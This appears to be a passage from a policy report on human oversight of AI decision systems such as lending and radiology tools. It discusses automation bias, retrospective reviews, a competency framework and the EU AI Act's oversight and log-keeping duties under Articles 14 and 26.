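Bader recommends that companies treat overrides and near misses as chances to learn, but cites no evidence that this improves anyone's judgement. Reviewing only overrides would also miss cases where people relied too much on the AI.

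Bader also suggests that companies record what the AI ranked, filtered, summarised or presented as the default, as well as who approved the result. These records could make a review more informative. For example, if the bank's system puts the strongest applications first and preselects "approve", a log of officers' final decisions would show neither influence.

Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, come closer to recommending regular reviews. Their training framework for engineers, ethics committees, policymakers and students lists 119 measures, one of which is that an organisation "periodically reassesses reliance patterns as systems evolve or scale". Reassessing when a system changes makes sense because what officers have learned about its mistakes may no longer apply after the bank retrains it.

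However, the measure does not specify how often to do this, how to measure reliance or who should take part. Managers could follow it by checking the override rate twice a year without any officer re-examining a decision, which would not be a retrospective in the sense used here.

Prégent and Grinbaum cite no study showing that this measure works. Academic, policy and industry partners in a European project proposed measures for six uses of AI, and the project then revised the list. The partners' experience may be valuable, but agreeing that a measure is sensible is not the same as testing how it affects people's judgement.

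The framework's 11 pilot sessions did not test this either. They involved 432 people, 250 of them in a single session. Participants discussed invented projects and, in most sessions, chose measures that might improve them, but nobody put the measures into practice. Prégent and Grinbaum did not measure what participants learned. They present the list as options that may not work in some settings.

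In one of the invented projects, the review can miss the cases that most need it. An AI system drafts reports for chest X-rays that it is more than 95% confident are normal, and a radiologist can accept each draft with one click. The hospitals expect to handle up to 40% of reports this way. After the radiologist signs a report, the system compares it with its own interpretation and sends any substantial difference for a second review. But if the radiologist accepted the draft unchanged, there will be no difference to find, so the reports that people checked least would never reach a second reader.

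Informal observations from the pilots suggest that beginners in group discussions may defer to a more experienced participant, and that groups may report their decisions at the end instead of reconsidering them. Both could easily happen in a lending team. Prégent and Grinbaum propose that people question each step of a colleague's reasoning and ask what would change that colleague's mind.

*How to Use AI Without Eroding Critical Thinking* (Tamisier-Fayard, Evgeniou and Fayard, 2026), which offers business school advice on designing AI use, also draws on a mixture of evidence: existing research, studies of organisations and interviews with executives. Interviews can reveal managers' worries, but managers are poorly placed to notice a gradual loss of skill. Managers at the Finnish accounting firm thought everything was going well until they withdrew the software.

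Tamisier-Fayard and colleagues warn that companies cutting entry-level jobs may later run short of people with the experience to become middle managers, while reliance on AI may increase the need for experts who can check its output. This could undermine any review. A bank that stopped training junior officers could still hold monthly review meetings, but it might eventually have nobody who could recognise a bad loan.

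### When the EU's rules will apply

The EU's AI Act will impose legal duties on many organisations that use AI for important decisions. It places the strictest requirements on systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's credit or select job applicants.

These requirements do not apply yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July, postponed them. The date for systems used in areas such as employment and credit assessment moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

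### What the law requires of human oversight

*Article 14*, published online by the European Commission, mainly concerns how companies design and supply high-risk AI systems. People must be able to oversee a system effectively while it is in use, which includes understanding its limits, interpreting its output, overriding it and stopping it.

The supplier must also enable these people to stay aware of automation bias, which Article 14 describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output. That description clearly covers following a wrong recommendation, but it less clearly covers missing a problem that the system did not flag.

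Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to change behaviour, since training about it was only partly effective in Skitka's experiments. A supplier can warn officers about over-reliance, but the bank decides how many files they have to finish in a day.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out duties for the organisations that use these systems. In its wording before the July amendment, they must:

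- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor how the system operates, following the supplier's instructions;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if they control them.

Neither article requires staff to review past decisions or organisations to measure whether staff's judgement has changed. The monitoring duty concerns the system, so a bank could confirm every month that its AI was as accurate as before while its officers gradually stopped opening the files.

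Article 26 lets organisations decide how to arrange oversight, so a bank could plan retrospectives or rely on an initial training course. The amended rules on AI literacy give it similar freedom. Organisations must take steps to develop their staff's understanding of AI, but AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that they do not have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level. Airline pilots and reactor operators, by contrast, must each meet minimum requirements for recent practice.

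### How to tell whether oversight works

It is also unclear how an organisation could prove that its oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes how hard it is to set clear standards for effective oversight, and for deciding when people recognise automation bias or understand a system well enough. Without such standards, a bank might offer attendance at monthly meetings as evidence of good oversight, although attendance does not measure judgement.

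Gaube and colleagues suggest judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They distinguish three increasingly demanding ways in which it can do this, which correspond roughly to the measures defined earlier:

| What people do | What the bank would need to measure |
|---|---|
| Take over when the AI fails | Unaided performance |
| Detect and correct the AI's errors | Over-reliance |
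| Achieve more with the AI than either could alone | Over-reliance, under-reliance and the AI's own accuracy |

After its reviews, the lending team in the original example was better at detecting the AI's errors, but it still made fewer correct decisions than the AI alone. A regulator's approval of the reviews would therefore have depended on whether it looked only at error detection or at overall accuracy.

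### Keeping the records a review needs

Under Article 26, a bank that follows the internal governance rules in EU financial services law automatically meets the duty to monitor its AI systems. It keeps the systems' logs as part of the records those rules require.

The six-month minimum could be far too short for reviews. A loan may default long after that, and a bank that had deleted the log could no longer check what the AI had recommended. Article 26 also requires a retention period that suits the system's purpose, so keeping logs for six months will not always satisfy it. The automatic log may also leave out what the loan officer thought before seeing the recommendation. The bank would have to record that separately and keep it until it knew how the loan had turned out.
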